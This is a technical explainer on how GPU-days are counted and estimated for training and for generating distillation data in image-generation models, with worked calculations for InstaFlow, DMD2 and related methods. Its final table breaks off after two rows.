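# Comparing generative models by GPU-days: how training and data-generation costs are estimated

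## What is a GPU-day, and what does it measure?

A GPU-day is one graphics processing unit (GPU) in use for 24 hours. GPUs can do many small calculations at once, which makes them well suited to training neural networks. Training means adjusting a network's millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Researchers who build image generators use GPU-days to report how much GPU time a model took to train and to compare it with other models.

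GPU-days are the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days they ran. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines the unit this way. Training a model on 8 GPUs for 3 days uses 24 GPU-days, and so does running one GPU for 24 days. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so either run uses 576 GPU-hours. The count can include idle time. *Permute-then-Adapt* (2026), a paper on matching images with captions, defines GPU-hours as the number of GPUs allocated to the job multiplied by the hours that passed, and an allocated GPU may spend some of those hours waiting.

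### Chip time, elapsed time, operations and money

GPU-days measure chip time. It is easy to confuse chip time with elapsed time, with the number of arithmetic operations, or with money.

In *StyleGAN-T*, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023) trained a text-to-image model on 64 A100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia released in 2020. Training took 28 days and used 1,792 A100-days of chip time, which would take a single A100 almost five years.

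*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, gives all four quantities for one project. Training took about 250,000 GPU-hours of chip time (some 10,400 GPU-days). The main phase lasted 23 days. The chips performed about 5.7 × 10²² operations. The estimated cost of about €500,000 is just the chip time multiplied by an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, and prices vary a lot. *Asuka-FM* (2026), on training an image generator with consumer hardware, uses a rental price of $2.89 an hour for Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip and $0.33 for an RTX 4090 gaming card.

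A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of real numbers as a computer stores them, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's peak speed is listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. For the A100, it is 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. Where nobody has measured it, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Multiplying chip time by peak speed and utilisation gives the number of operations.

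The amount of work done in a GPU-day varies, partly because some chips are faster than others. In *StableRep* (2023), a study that trained vision models on synthetic pictures, the image generator Stable Diffusion needed about 0.8 seconds per image on an A100 and 2.3 seconds on the older V100. At those speeds, an A100 generates about 108,000 images in a day and a V100 generates fewer than 38,000.

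Software also affects the number of GPU-days, so a high figure can result from slow code as well as from a demanding model. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) timed the training of a small image model on V100s with two versions of their code. The plain version processed 37.0 images per second on each chip, at 20% utilisation. Giving each GPU more images at a time and merging some of the operations raised the speed to 74.1 images per second and utilisation to 41%. At those speeds, a V100-day covers 3.2 million images with the plain code and 6.4 million with the faster code.

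### Iterations, batch size and throughput

A training iteration is one small update of the model's weights, computed from a batch of examples. The batch size is the number of examples in that batch, so multiplying it by the number of iterations gives the total number of examples processed. For instance, *Rectified Diffusion* (2024) used 200,000 iterations with a batch size of 128, which comes to 25.6 million examples. The training set had 1.6 million images, so each image was used about 16 times.

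Iteration counts are misleading without batch sizes. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the method behind Stable Diffusion, covers two models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first took 79 V100-days to train for 2.9 million iterations, while the second took 271 V100-days for only 178,000 iterations. Their batch sizes were 64 and 1,200, so they processed similar numbers of images, about 186 million and 214 million. Most of the remaining difference in GPU-days is presumably because the second model works on a finer-grained version of each image.

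Throughput is the number of iterations or images that one GPU processes in a given time. Researchers report it in several forms, so readers need to know which one a paper uses. Dhariwal and Nichol give images per second for a single V100. *SenseFlow* (2025) gives seconds per iteration for a machine with eight A100s. At 6.4 seconds each, 18,000 iterations take 32 hours, which is 256 GPU-hours.

### How image generators are built and run

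Most comparisons include three families of model, which differ in how many forward passes (runs of an input through the network) they need to make an image. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of a generator network, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network, which scores how real an image looks. Training adjusts the discriminator so that its scores separate real images from generated ones, and the generator so that its images score higher. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes an image in a single forward pass. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), a GAN with a billion weights produces an image 512 pixels wide in 0.13 seconds. But Dhariwal and Nichol note that GAN training often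 collapses without carefully chosen settings.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, the computer takes a real image $x_0$, draws some random noise $\epsilon$ and a random noise level $t$, and mixes them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level rises, so $x_t$ goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. The network estimates the noise from $x_t$ and $t$, and its estimate is written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Training minimizes the squared error $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$. It is steadier than training a GAN because the network doesn't compete with a second network.

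Each training example needs only one noise level, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Generating an image takes many more passes, because the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each sampling step, with at least one forward pass per step. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 steps for most of their ImageNet results and 1,000 for some other image sets. Better sampling methods have since reduced the number of steps. In *InstaFlow*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion with 25 steps, which took 0.88 seconds per image on an A100.

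An autoregressive image model treats an image as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. A separate network first turns the image into tokens, codes that each stand for a small part of it. The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. To generate an image, it predicts one token at a time, adding each to the sequence until the image is complete. The models in *Unlocking Any-Order Generation in Pretrained Autoregressive Image Models* (2026) use 256 or 576 tokens per image, so generating an image one token at a time takes hundreds of passes through the model.

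Distillation can avoid the many passes by training a student model to reproduce what a slower or larger teacher model does. Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion as the teacher. They ran it on 3.2 million different random noise inputs and stored each input with the resulting image. They then trained a student on these pairs to turn noise into an image in one step. The student takes 0.09 seconds per image, compared with 0.88 for the teacher. Generating the pairs takes GPU time in addition to the time spent training the student.

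### What FID scores

A cost figure means little without some measure of what the money bought. For image generators the usual measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which scores how close a set of generated images is to a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-V3 turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its content. For each set, one then computes the average of those lists, $\mu$, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, which captures how the numbers vary together. With $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones,

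$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower scores are better, and two identical sets score zero. In the distillation experiment above, the 25-step teacher scored 22.8 and the one-step student scored 40.9. Liu and colleagues lowered the student's score to 31.0 by first retraining the teacher to take a straighter route from noise to image.

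FID scores a set of images, not a single picture, and it does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Dhariwal and Nichol chose it because it reflects both the realism and the variety of the images, but they warned that it is an imperfect substitute for human judgement.

The score also depends heavily on which real images serve as the reference. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe content in training data, reports that the same model has an FID of 27.9 against COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and 4.6 against images from its own training set. The number of images also matters. The smaller InstaFlow model scored 23.4 in a test with 5,000 images from one edition of COCO and 13.1 in a test with 30,000 from another. Differences between scoring programs tend to be smaller. In one case in the latent diffusion paper, two programs gave 2.95 and 3.0.

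FID and chip time are therefore safest to read together within one study. For example, *Imagine Before You Draw* (2026) trained an autoregressive image model with and without an added planning stage, using the same test and the same type of chip (the H800, a relative of the H100). The version with planning reached an FID of 24.56 after about 904 GPU-hours, and the version without it needed 1,520.

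### From V100-days to GB200-hours

Around 2021, researchers measured compute in V100-days, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2017. Dhariwal and Nichol's V100-day figures became a reference point for others. The latent diffusion team trained nearly all its models on a single A100 but converted its training times into V100-days to compare them with Dhariwal and Nichol's. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) restated the compute for GLIDE, an OpenAI image generator, from 400 A100-days to 19,200 V100-hours.

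By 2023 the A100-day was becoming the usual unit. Liu and colleagues reported 199 A100-days for InstaFlow and listed its rivals in the same unit. Since then, newer chips have again led papers to use different units, and hours have become more common than days. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) reports about 1.1 million H200-hours for its whole project. *No Safe Dose* reports separate totals of about 3,400 hours on H100s and 2,900 on the newer GB200s. Adding such totals requires an assumed conversion rate between chips, such as the one in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which counts an H100-hour as up to three A100-hours.

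### Where a published figure comes from

Some figures are calculated from the timestamps that training software logs when a run starts and when it saves its progress. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), on how generative models learn rules, uses this method to estimate a total of about 1,590 GPU-hours, or 66 GPU-days, for 191 runs. Figures of this kind are the most reliable, provided that somebody kept the records. *Unlocking Any-Order Generation* gives 64 GPU-hours for one model (eight H200s for about eight hours), but the hours for its other models were not logged.

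Other figures are extrapolated from measured throughput. A team times a short stretch of training and scales the result up to the full number of iterations. Liu and colleagues found that one A100-day covered 100,000 iterations with a batch size of 4, or the generation of 200,000 noise-image pairs, and calculated from these rates that their first successful distilled model took 24.65 A100-days. Such an estimate is sound as long as the speed stays the same, but it leaves out crashes, restarts and any slowdown that didn't occur during the timed stretch.

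The weakest figures are inferences by outsiders. Liu and colleagues also estimated the compute needed for a rival method, progressive distillation, whose developers had published only ranges for the number of updates at each stage. They took the low end for most stages but the high end for two, including the last and longest, and applied the speed of their own A100s. They call the result, 108.8 A100-days, a lower bound because it leaves out part of the training, but using the low end for every stage would have roughly halved it. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a language model cheaply, includes an estimate for a competitor, MobileLLM-R1, that is based on even less information. MobileLLM-R1's developers had disclosed that they used 128 GPUs for a rough number of days, but not the type of GPU. The *Puro-2B* team assumed A100s, because an earlier model in the MobileLLM series had used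 them, and arrived at 30,720 to 43,008 GPU-hours.

Estimates of this kind can also be inconsistent. *Asuka-FM* lists FLUX.1, a commercial image generator, at more than 100,000 H100 hours and more than $175,000. At the paper's own price of $2.89 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost $289,000.

One table can mix GPU-day figures of very different quality. Dhariwal and Nichol compared their own diffusion models with two GANs. For StyleGAN2, they scaled up a published throughput of 25 million images in 32 days and 13 hours on one V100. For BigGAN-deep, they had only its developers' rough estimates of time on Google's TPU chips, which they converted by assuming that two TPU-days equal one V100-day. For the smallest images in the comparison, this gave a range of 64 to 128 V100-days, so the BigGAN-deep figure alone is uncertain by a factor of two.

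## How are training iterations and batch sizes turned into GPU-days?

Researchers usually publish a model's batch size and number of iterations, even when they leave out how long training took. Converting these numbers into GPU-days requires a benchmark: the number of iterations that one GPU completes in a day at a known batch size. Training often consists of several stages with different settings. The cost of one stage is

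$$\text{GPU-days}=\frac{B}{b}\times\frac{N}{R}$$

where $B$ is the batch size in that stage, $N$ is the number of iterations, $b$ is the batch size in the benchmark, and $R$ is the number of iterations that one GPU completes per day at batch size $b$. The cost of the whole training is the sum over all stages.

The fraction $N/R$ is the number of days one GPU would need at the benchmark batch size. The factor $B/b$ adjusts for the actual batch size, assuming that a batch twice as large takes twice as long. The number of GPUs doesn't appear in the formula, which amounts to assuming that eight GPUs finish the work in exactly an eighth of the time. Neither assumption is quite true, and the size of the error depends on the set-up.

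### The InstaFlow calculation

Liu and colleagues used this method for InstaFlow, their one-step version of Stable Diffusion, and published enough detail for readers to check each step. At a batch size of 4, they measured 100,000 training iterations per A100-day with an L2 loss and 86,000 with an LPIPS loss.

A loss measures the error that training tries to reduce. The L2 loss adds up the squared differences between the numbers in the student's output and those in the target. It is quick to compute, but it can be large for two pictures that look alike to a person, such as a picture and a slightly shifted copy of it. LPIPS feeds both pictures into an image-recognition network (here AlexNet) and compares the network's internal responses. This comparison matches human judgements of similarity better, but running the extra network makes each iteration about 16% longer.

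The team began with a pilot, which had three costs. They generated 3.2 million noise-image pairs at 200,000 pairs per A100-day, a rate that depends mostly on the number of sampling steps. They then retrained Stable Diffusion to take a straighter route from noise to image, a procedure called reflow, for 50,000 iterations with the L2 loss. Finally, they distilled the result into a one-step student for another 50,000 iterations with LPIPS. Both training stages had a batch size of 32:

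$$\frac{3{,}200{,}000}{200{,}000}+\frac{32}{4}\times\frac{50{,}000}{100{,}000}+\frac{32}{4}\times\frac{50{,}000}{86{,}000}=16+4+4.65=24.65$$

The benchmark fits the pilot well, since the pilot split a batch of 32 across eight A100s and so gave each GPU four examples, as in the timed test. The benchmark omits only the time the GPUs spent exchanging results. At its rates, the two training stages would have taken about 26 hours on the eight GPUs.

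The formula also shows that the pilot was a fair test of reflow. Liu and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion directly, without reflow, using the same number of pairs and 100,000 iterations with LPIPS. The formula gives 25.3 A100-days for this run, slightly more than for the version with reflow, which produced much better images.

Training for the final model, InstaFlow-0.9B, used the same number of pairs but ran longer and with larger batches. The table shows the formula's result for every stage beside the published figure.

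| Stage | Batch size | Iterations | Loss | A100-days by the formula | A100-days as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating pairs | – | – | – | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Reflow, stage 1 | 64 | 70,000 | L2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Reflow, stage 2 | 1,024 | 25,000 | L2 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Distillation, stage 1 | 1,024 | 21,500 | L2 | 55.0 | 54.4 |
| Distillation, stage 2 | 1,024 | 18,000 | LPIPS | 53.6 | 53.6 |
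| Total | | | | 199.8 | 199.2 |

The second reflow stage has about a third as many iterations as the first but takes almost six times as many GPU-days, because each batch is 16 times larger.

The only mismatch is in the first distillation stage. The published 54.4 A100-days would be right for 21,250 iterations, so either that figure or the iteration count is probably slightly wrong, though this changes the total by only 0.3%. The match in all the other rows suggests that the published GPU-days for each stage were calculated with the formula rather than measured. If so, the well-known figure of 199 A100-days is an estimate, even though the team ran the training itself.

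A benchmark is valid only for the network it was measured on. Liu and colleagues also trained a larger student, InstaFlow-1.7B, whose network is two copies of the original in a row, with some parts removed. Its first distillation stage ran for 110,000 iterations at a batch size of 64. The original benchmark would give 17.6 A100-days, but the published figure is 35.2, exactly twice that. The team presumably counted each pass through the double network as two passes through the single one. Doubling doesn't quite reproduce the figure for the short second stage (2,500 iterations at a batch size of 320 with LPIPS). It gives 4.65 A100-days, while the published figure is 4.4.

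### Estimating the cost of another team's model

The same benchmark can help estimate the GPU-days used to train somebody else's model, as long as the network is similar and the training schedule is public. Liu and colleagues did this for progressive distillation, the main earlier method for making Stable Diffusion faster. In each round of progressive distillation, a student learns to cover in one sampling step what its teacher covers in two, then becomes the teacher for the next round. The number of steps halves each time, so going from 512 steps to one takes nine rounds.

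The team took the schedule from *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022), which gives a batch size of 512 but only ranges for the number of iterations. These are 2,000 to 5,000 for most rounds and 10,000 to 50,000 for the rounds that end at four, two and one steps. Liu and colleagues assumed 2,000 iterations for each of the first five rounds, then 5,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 50,000. This adds up to 85,000:

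$$\frac{512}{4}\times\frac{85{,}000}{100{,}000}=108.8\ \text{A100-days}$$

The low end of the range for every round gives 42,000 iterations and 53.8 A100-days, and the high end gives 180,000 iterations and 230.4 A100-days. *Latent Consistency Models* (2023), a paper on a competing method, describes the same schedule as 2,500 iterations for most rounds and 20,000 for the last three, or 75,000 in total. That is fairly close to what Liu and colleagues assumed.

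This lower bound leaves out two kinds of work. One is a stage before the rounds begin, in which a student learns to produce the guided result in a single pass. With guidance, Stable Diffusion normally runs its network twice per sampling step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. According to *Latent Consistency Models*, this preliminary stage took 3,000 iterations at a batch size of 512. At the InstaFlow rate, the student's share is only about 4 A100-days.

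The estimate also leaves out the teacher's compute, which is a much larger omission. In every iteration of every round, the teacher takes two sampling steps to produce the student's target. Updating the student takes a forward and a backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. The teacher's two steps add two more forward passes. On this rough count, the rounds take about five-thirds of the estimated compute, or 181 A100-days instead of 108.8. The preliminary stage brings the total to nearly 190.

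The published number, 108.8, is best treated as a rough estimate that is probably too low, not as a strict lower bound. If the developers used the fewest iterations in every round, the same corrections give a total of only about 96 A100-days.

*Latent Consistency Models* trained a lower-compute version of progressive distillation to compare with its own method. It used a batch size of 72, because 512 requires at least 32 A100s. At the InstaFlow rate, and again counting only the student's updates, the 100,000 iterations come to 18 A100-days.

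### Extrapolating from short timed runs

Someone who has a method's code can run it briefly and scale up the time to estimate the full training time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* to compare their distillation method with earlier ones. They set up each earlier method in the same software, waited until training had stabilised, and timed a few iterations on two A100s.

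For progressive distillation on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs only 32 pixels wide, 320 iterations took 140.5 seconds. The original training had 800,000 iterations, so the estimate is

$$\frac{800{,}000}{320}\times\frac{140.5\times 2}{3{,}600}=195.1\ \text{A100-hours}$$

or 8.1 A100-days. The factor of 2 is there because both GPUs were in use. Since Zhou and colleagues ran the actual algorithm, their timing includes the teacher's two steps, which are missing from the InstaFlow estimate.

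The timed stretch can be a tiny fraction of the full training. Consistency distillation trains a student model to produce the teacher's final image from any point on the teacher's sampling path. Its estimate of 1,156 A100-hours comes from timing 20 iterations, which took about 52 seconds, and scaling up by a factor of 40,000. A one-second timing error would change the estimate by 22 A100-hours.

A short test can also miss changes that happen later in training. Consistency trajectory models, a related method, add a GAN-style discriminator halfway through. Zhou and colleagues measured 21.5 seconds per 20 iterations before the discriminator was added and 38.5 seconds after. They estimated that the whole training run takes 83.3 A100-hours. Using only the speed of the first half would have given 59.7 A100-hours.

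Zhou and colleagues needed a further extrapolation for ImageNet because the earlier teams had used a batch size of 2,048, usually on 64 GPUs. Zhou's team timed a batch size of 256 on two GPUs and multiplied the result by 8, the ratio of the two batch sizes. For progressive distillation, this gave 5,533 A100-hours, or about 231 A100-days.

This estimate is presented as an upper bound, but whether it is one depends on how the GPUs process the large batch. If the same two GPUs processed it in portions, the real cost would be slightly lower than the estimate, because they would update the weights once per iteration, while multiplying by 8 counts eight updates. Normally, however, each of the 64 GPUs keeps its own copy of the weights and has to update it and exchange results with all the others. Each GPU would also process only 32 images at a time, compared with 128 if the two GPUs in the test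 shared their batch equally. These differences could push the real cost above the estimate.

Dhariwal and Nichol based their StyleGAN2 estimate on the training speed Nvidia had published with the code, rather than timing it themselves. Nvidia listed 32 days and 13 hours for 25 million images on one V100, or about 768,000 images per V100-day. At that speed, the 130 V100-days in their comparison for a model trained on pictures of horses correspond to about 100 million training images, and the 115 V100-days for a model trained on cats correspond to about 88 million.

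The estimate of 130 GPU-days for the horse model is the time that one V100 would have needed to train it. According to the supplement to the StyleGAN2 paper (Karras, 2020), all training ran on machines with eight V100s. The estimate leaves out any time lost by splitting the work among the eight GPUs.

Published speeds also go out of date quickly. Paperspace, a cloud-computing company, reproduced Nvidia's timings for StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of the same GAN. One V100 processes 25 million images in 6 days and 21 hours, about a fifth of the older figure. The images are 256 pixels wide, as in Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison. The difference presumably comes from faster code and different default settings, so an estimate has to use the speed of the exact version the researchers trained.

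### When cost isn't proportional to batch size

Nvidia's timings for StyleGAN2-ADA cover different numbers of GPUs, so they can test the assumption that splitting the work across GPUs does not increase the total GPU-days. The table shows them converted into V100-days for 25 million images. If the assumption were exactly right, all the numbers in a row would be the same.

| Image width in pixels | 1 GPU | 2 GPUs | 4 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
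|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| 512 | 21.9 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| 1,024 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 49.0 |

The assumption is accurate to within about 6% for the two larger sizes, but for the smallest, eight GPUs use 70% more GPU time in total than one. This is probably because each GPU's share of the batch is too small to keep it fully busy. At 256 pixels, memory use per GPU falls from 5.2 GB with four GPUs to 3.2 GB with eight, which suggests that each GPU gets a smaller share.

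Larger batches, rather than other changes to the code, also seem to explain most of the speedup that Dhariwal and Nichol's 128-pixel model got from the faster version of their code. That version processed 32 images per GPU at a time instead of 4, and the speed more than doubled, from 11.5 to 24.8 images per second. For their largest model, memory limits kept the number at 2 images per GPU, and the speed rose by only about 20%. Someone who timed the 128-pixel model with 4 images per GPU and then applied the formula to a run with 32 could overestimate the GPU-days by a factor of up to two.

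Communication between machines adds GPU time when training spreads over several of them. Engineers tested a multi-machine version of StyleGAN2 on Nvidia's Selene supercomputer, using machines with eight A100s each. When they quadrupled the number of GPUs but kept the total batch size at 64, each GPU's share fell from 8 images to 2. Training became only 2.5 times faster, so it used 60% more GPU time. When they let the total batch grow so that each GPU always had 8 images, they lost only about 2%. The formula therefore depends most on whether each GPU has as much to do at a time as it had in the benchmark.

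Gradient accumulation can keep that amount constant. A gradient is the set of numbers, computed in the backward pass, that shows how to change each weight. A GPU can add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights, which allows a batch size too large to fit in its memory at once. *AnimateDiff-Lightning* (2024), a paper on distilling a video generator, used 64 A100s that each had room for only one training example at a time, so it accumulated gradients over four rounds to reach a batch size of 256.

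Liu and colleagues did the same for every batch size above 32. On eight GPUs with four examples each, a batch of 1,024 takes 32 rounds. Each GPU still processes four examples at a time, as in the benchmark, so multiplying the benchmark's GPU time by 256, as in the InstaFlow estimate, is quite accurate. If anything, the result is slightly too high, because the GPUs update the weights once per 32 rounds instead of after each one. The estimate does depend on counting iterations correctly. If the iteration count in a training log includes every round, combining it with the full batch size would make the estimate 32 times too high.

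The formula also fails when the image size changes during training, unless each size is calculated as a separate stage. Suppose a team trains StyleGAN2-ADA on 12.5 million images at 256 pixels and then on 12.5 million at 1,024 pixels. With the one-GPU timings above, this takes about 26.5 V100-days. Applying the first half's speed to the whole run would give 6.9, and applying the second half's would give 46.1. Pixel counts are a poor substitute for timing each size. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of pixels, but in these timings it multiplies the training time by 3.2 from 256 to 512 pixels and by 2.1 from 512 to 1,024.

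### Checking estimates against running times

If the researchers kept logs, as they did for *The two clocks and the innovation window*, they don't need a benchmark, and the total includes slow stretches that a short test might miss.

Many recent papers give a running time for each model but don't make clear where it comes from. *AHPA* (Min, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up the training of diffusion models, estimates about 112 hours on eight A100s for its largest model, or 896 GPU-hours (37 A100-days). It also reports a training speed of 7.4 iterations per second at its batch size of 256. At that speed, the 400,000 iterations would take only about 15 hours.

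Saving progress and testing the model during training take some time, but are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The two figures would agree if the speed test had used about 60 GPUs. Min and colleagues give the type of GPU used in that test but not the number, so the speed they report can't be converted into GPU-days.

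## How is the cost of generating training data counted?

Some distillation methods can't be trained on real images alone, because the student has to learn which image the teacher makes from each noise input. Researchers must first run the teacher to generate these noise-image pairs.

The images are useless for training the student without the matching noise. Kang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024). A one-step student trained on 50,000 matched pairs reached an FID of 8.51. When they shuffled the pairs so that each noise input came with the wrong image, the FID was above 200. The FID was equally bad when the teacher added fresh random noise at each sampling step, because the starting noise then no longer determines the image.

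The cost of the pairs is

$$\text{GPU-days for data}=\frac{P}{r}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs needed and $r$ is the number that one GPU makes per day. For InstaFlow, at 200,000 pairs per A100-day, this came to 16 A100-days.

### What determines the speed

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a rate of 200,000 pairs per day means 0.43 seconds per pair. Nearly all of this time goes into passes through the teacher's network:

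$$\text{seconds per pair}\approx S\times g\times\tau$$

Here $S$ is the number of sampling steps, $g$ is the number of passes per step, and $\tau$ is the time one pass takes per image. Liu and colleagues used 25 steps with guidance, which takes two passes per step, so each pair needed 50 passes of about 9 milliseconds each.

Generation time grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) lists Stable Diffusion at 2.59 seconds per image with 50 steps and 10.25 seconds with 200. If Liu's team had used 50 steps instead of 25, generating its pairs would have taken about 32 A100-days. Some samplers also need extra passes, even without guidance. For CIFAR-10, Kang's team used a sampler that takes 35 passes for 18 steps because it corrects every step except the last with a second pass.

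Papers differ in whether they count the extra passes for guidance. Yin and colleagues list 100 passes for a teacher that takes 50 steps. Kang and colleagues report 150 million network evaluations for 3 million pairs, which is one evaluation per step if each pair takes 50 steps. They used guidance, so the actual number was probably 300 million.

The time per pass depends on the network's size and the image resolution. SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, has about three times as many weights in its main network as the older model and makes images 1,024 pixels wide instead of 512. With 50 steps on an A100, SDXL takes 5.60 seconds per image, compared with 2.59 for the older model.

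Batch size affects the estimate because a GPU that makes one image at a time is partly idle. Liu's team measured 0.88 seconds per image at a batch size of 1, about twice the time per pair at a batch size of 16. Using 0.88 seconds to estimate the GPU time for the pairs would give 33 A100-days instead of 16. Papers usually report the time for a single image because that is how long a user waits, so estimates based on it tend to be too high.

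### Why the same pairs can be 65% or 8% of the cost

Generating the pairs took 16 A100-days, which is 65% of the compute for the InstaFlow pilot (24.65 A100-days) but only 8% of the compute for the final model (199.2). The shares differ because training the final model reused each pair many times. In the pilot, reflow and distillation each had 1.6 million pairs and processed 1.6 million examples, so each stage used every pair once. For the final model, reflow processed about 30 million examples and distillation about 40 million, so they used each pair roughly 19 and 25 times, respectively.

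Stable Diffusion generated the pairs for reflow. The retrained model generated the pairs for distillation, because the student had to learn that model's way of turning noise into images. Each new teacher therefore requires new pairs. When the team tried a second round of reflow in the pilot, distilling the resulting model took another 1.6 million pairs, or 8 A100-days of generation. The FID improved only from 31.0 to 29.3.

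### When pairs cost more than training

With a slower teacher, generating the pairs can take more GPU time than everything else. Yin's team wanted to distill SDXL with an existing method, distribution matching distillation (DMD), using pairs for 12 million prompts. At about 5 seconds per pair, they estimated that generating the pairs would take about 700 A100-days. At InstaFlow's rate, the same number of pairs would take 60 A100-days.

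The team then developed DMD2, which doesn't require these pairs. Training its SDXL student took 64 A100s about 60 hours, or 160 A100-days. Generating the pairs alone would have taken more than four times as many A100-days.

That ratio depends heavily on the assumed number of pairs. DMD2's training used only 3 million prompts, and generating one pair for each would take about 174 A100-days, slightly more than the training took. The 700 A100-days are a projection, because the team never generated the 12 million pairs. If the 5 seconds per pair was measured by generating one image at a time, larger batches would reduce the GPU time further.

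### How DMD2 avoids the pairs

DMD trains a student whose images resemble the teacher's as a group, without requiring the same image from the same noise. It uses two diffusion models to judge the student's images. One is the teacher, which stays fixed. The other, called the critic, keeps training on the student's latest images. The student's weights $\theta$ change according to the difference between the two models' estimates:

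$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t,t)-s_{\text{critic}}(x_t,t)\big)\,\frac{dG_\theta(z)}{d\theta}\right]$$

$G_\theta(z)$ is the image the student generates from noise $z$, and $x_t$ is that image with noise added at level $t$. Each $s$ is a direction that would make the noisy image more typical of either the teacher's images or the student's. The update moves the student's images towards the teacher's and away from what is typical only of the student.

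The formula doesn't use stored images, so in principle the method needs no pairs of noise and teacher images. DMD used them because training was unstable without a second loss that compared the student's image with the teacher's for the same noise.

Yin and colleagues traced the instability to the critic, which did not adapt fast enough as the student changed. On ImageNet images 64 pixels wide, removing the second loss worsened the FID from 2.62 to 3.48. Updating the critic five times per student update brought the FID back to 2.61. The team then added a GAN discriminator trained to distinguish the student's images from real photographs, and the FID fell to 1.51.

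These changes add some work to training. Each update of the student requires five updates of the critic (ten when the teacher is Stable Diffusion), and the discriminator for the text-to-image models needed 500,000 real images. The totals are still modest. Distilling Stable Diffusion took 64 A100s about 26 hours, or 69 A100-days, and the standard ImageNet model took 14 A100-days.

DMD2 still used 10,000 pairs to briefly train its one-step SDXL student at the start, because the student otherwise produced blocky noise. At 5 seconds per pair, generating them would take one A100 about 14 hours.

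### Counting pairs and training together

GPU-days can combine training and data generation in one total, but only if a paper counts both. For CIFAR-10, Kang's team instead counted the total number of times a method runs the generator network. This count covers both making the training pairs and training on them, and it doesn't depend on the type of chip.

Their student was trained with the LPIPS loss for 76.8 million evaluations. Each pair added 35 more.

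| Pairs | Evaluations for pairs (millions) | Total evaluations (millions) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.8 | 78.6 | 8.51 |
| 200,000 | 7.0 | 83.8 | 3.85 |
| 500,000 | 17.5 | 94.3 | 3.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.0 | 111.8 | 3.16 |

Going from 50,000 to 500,000 pairs raised the total by only 20% and greatly improved the images. Adding another 500,000 pairs hardly helped. Consistency distillation, which doesn't need stored pairs, took 819.2 million evaluations to reach an FID of 3.67. A method that has to generate its own data can therefore still use less compute overall.

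The measure treats all evaluations as equal, but a training evaluation often includes a backward pass, in which case it takes about three times as much compute. Counting the student's training evaluations three times brings the total for a million pairs to about 265 million. Consistency distillation uses four evaluations per example, at least one of which needs a backward pass, so its total rises to at least 1,229 million. If only one of the four needs a backward pass, the gap narrows from more than sevenfold to between four- and fivefold.

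For text-to-image models, Kang and colleagues switch to A100-days, and the comparison is less complete. They list 43.6 A100-days for their method, Diffusion2GAN, with an FID of 9.29, and 183.2 for InstaFlow, with an FID of 13.10. The InstaFlow figure excludes the 16 A100-days for generating pairs, which InstaFlow's published total includes.

Diffusion2GAN's 43.6 A100-days also seem to leave out the time spent generating pairs. Its first stage, training without a discriminator, takes 36 A100-days for 150,000 iterations at a batch size of 256. At the speed the team measured on eight A100s, 127.5 images per second, training alone would take about 28 A100-days. The remaining 8 are too few to generate 3 million pairs, because each A100 would have to make 375,000 pairs per day, almost twice InstaFlow's rate, with twice as many steps.

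Halving InstaFlow's rate, to allow for 50 steps instead of 25, gives an estimate of 30 A100-days for generating the missing pairs. Using the time for a single image, 2.59 seconds, gives 90 A100-days. The table uses the same estimates for a second Stable Diffusion student, trained on pairs with stronger guidance. For SDXL, the table uses only the single-image time, so that estimate is probably too high.

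| Model | Pairs (millions) | A100-days for pairs | A100-days for training | Pairs as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstaFlow pilot | 3.2 | 16 | 8.65 | 65% |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | 3.2 | 16 | 183.2 | 8% |
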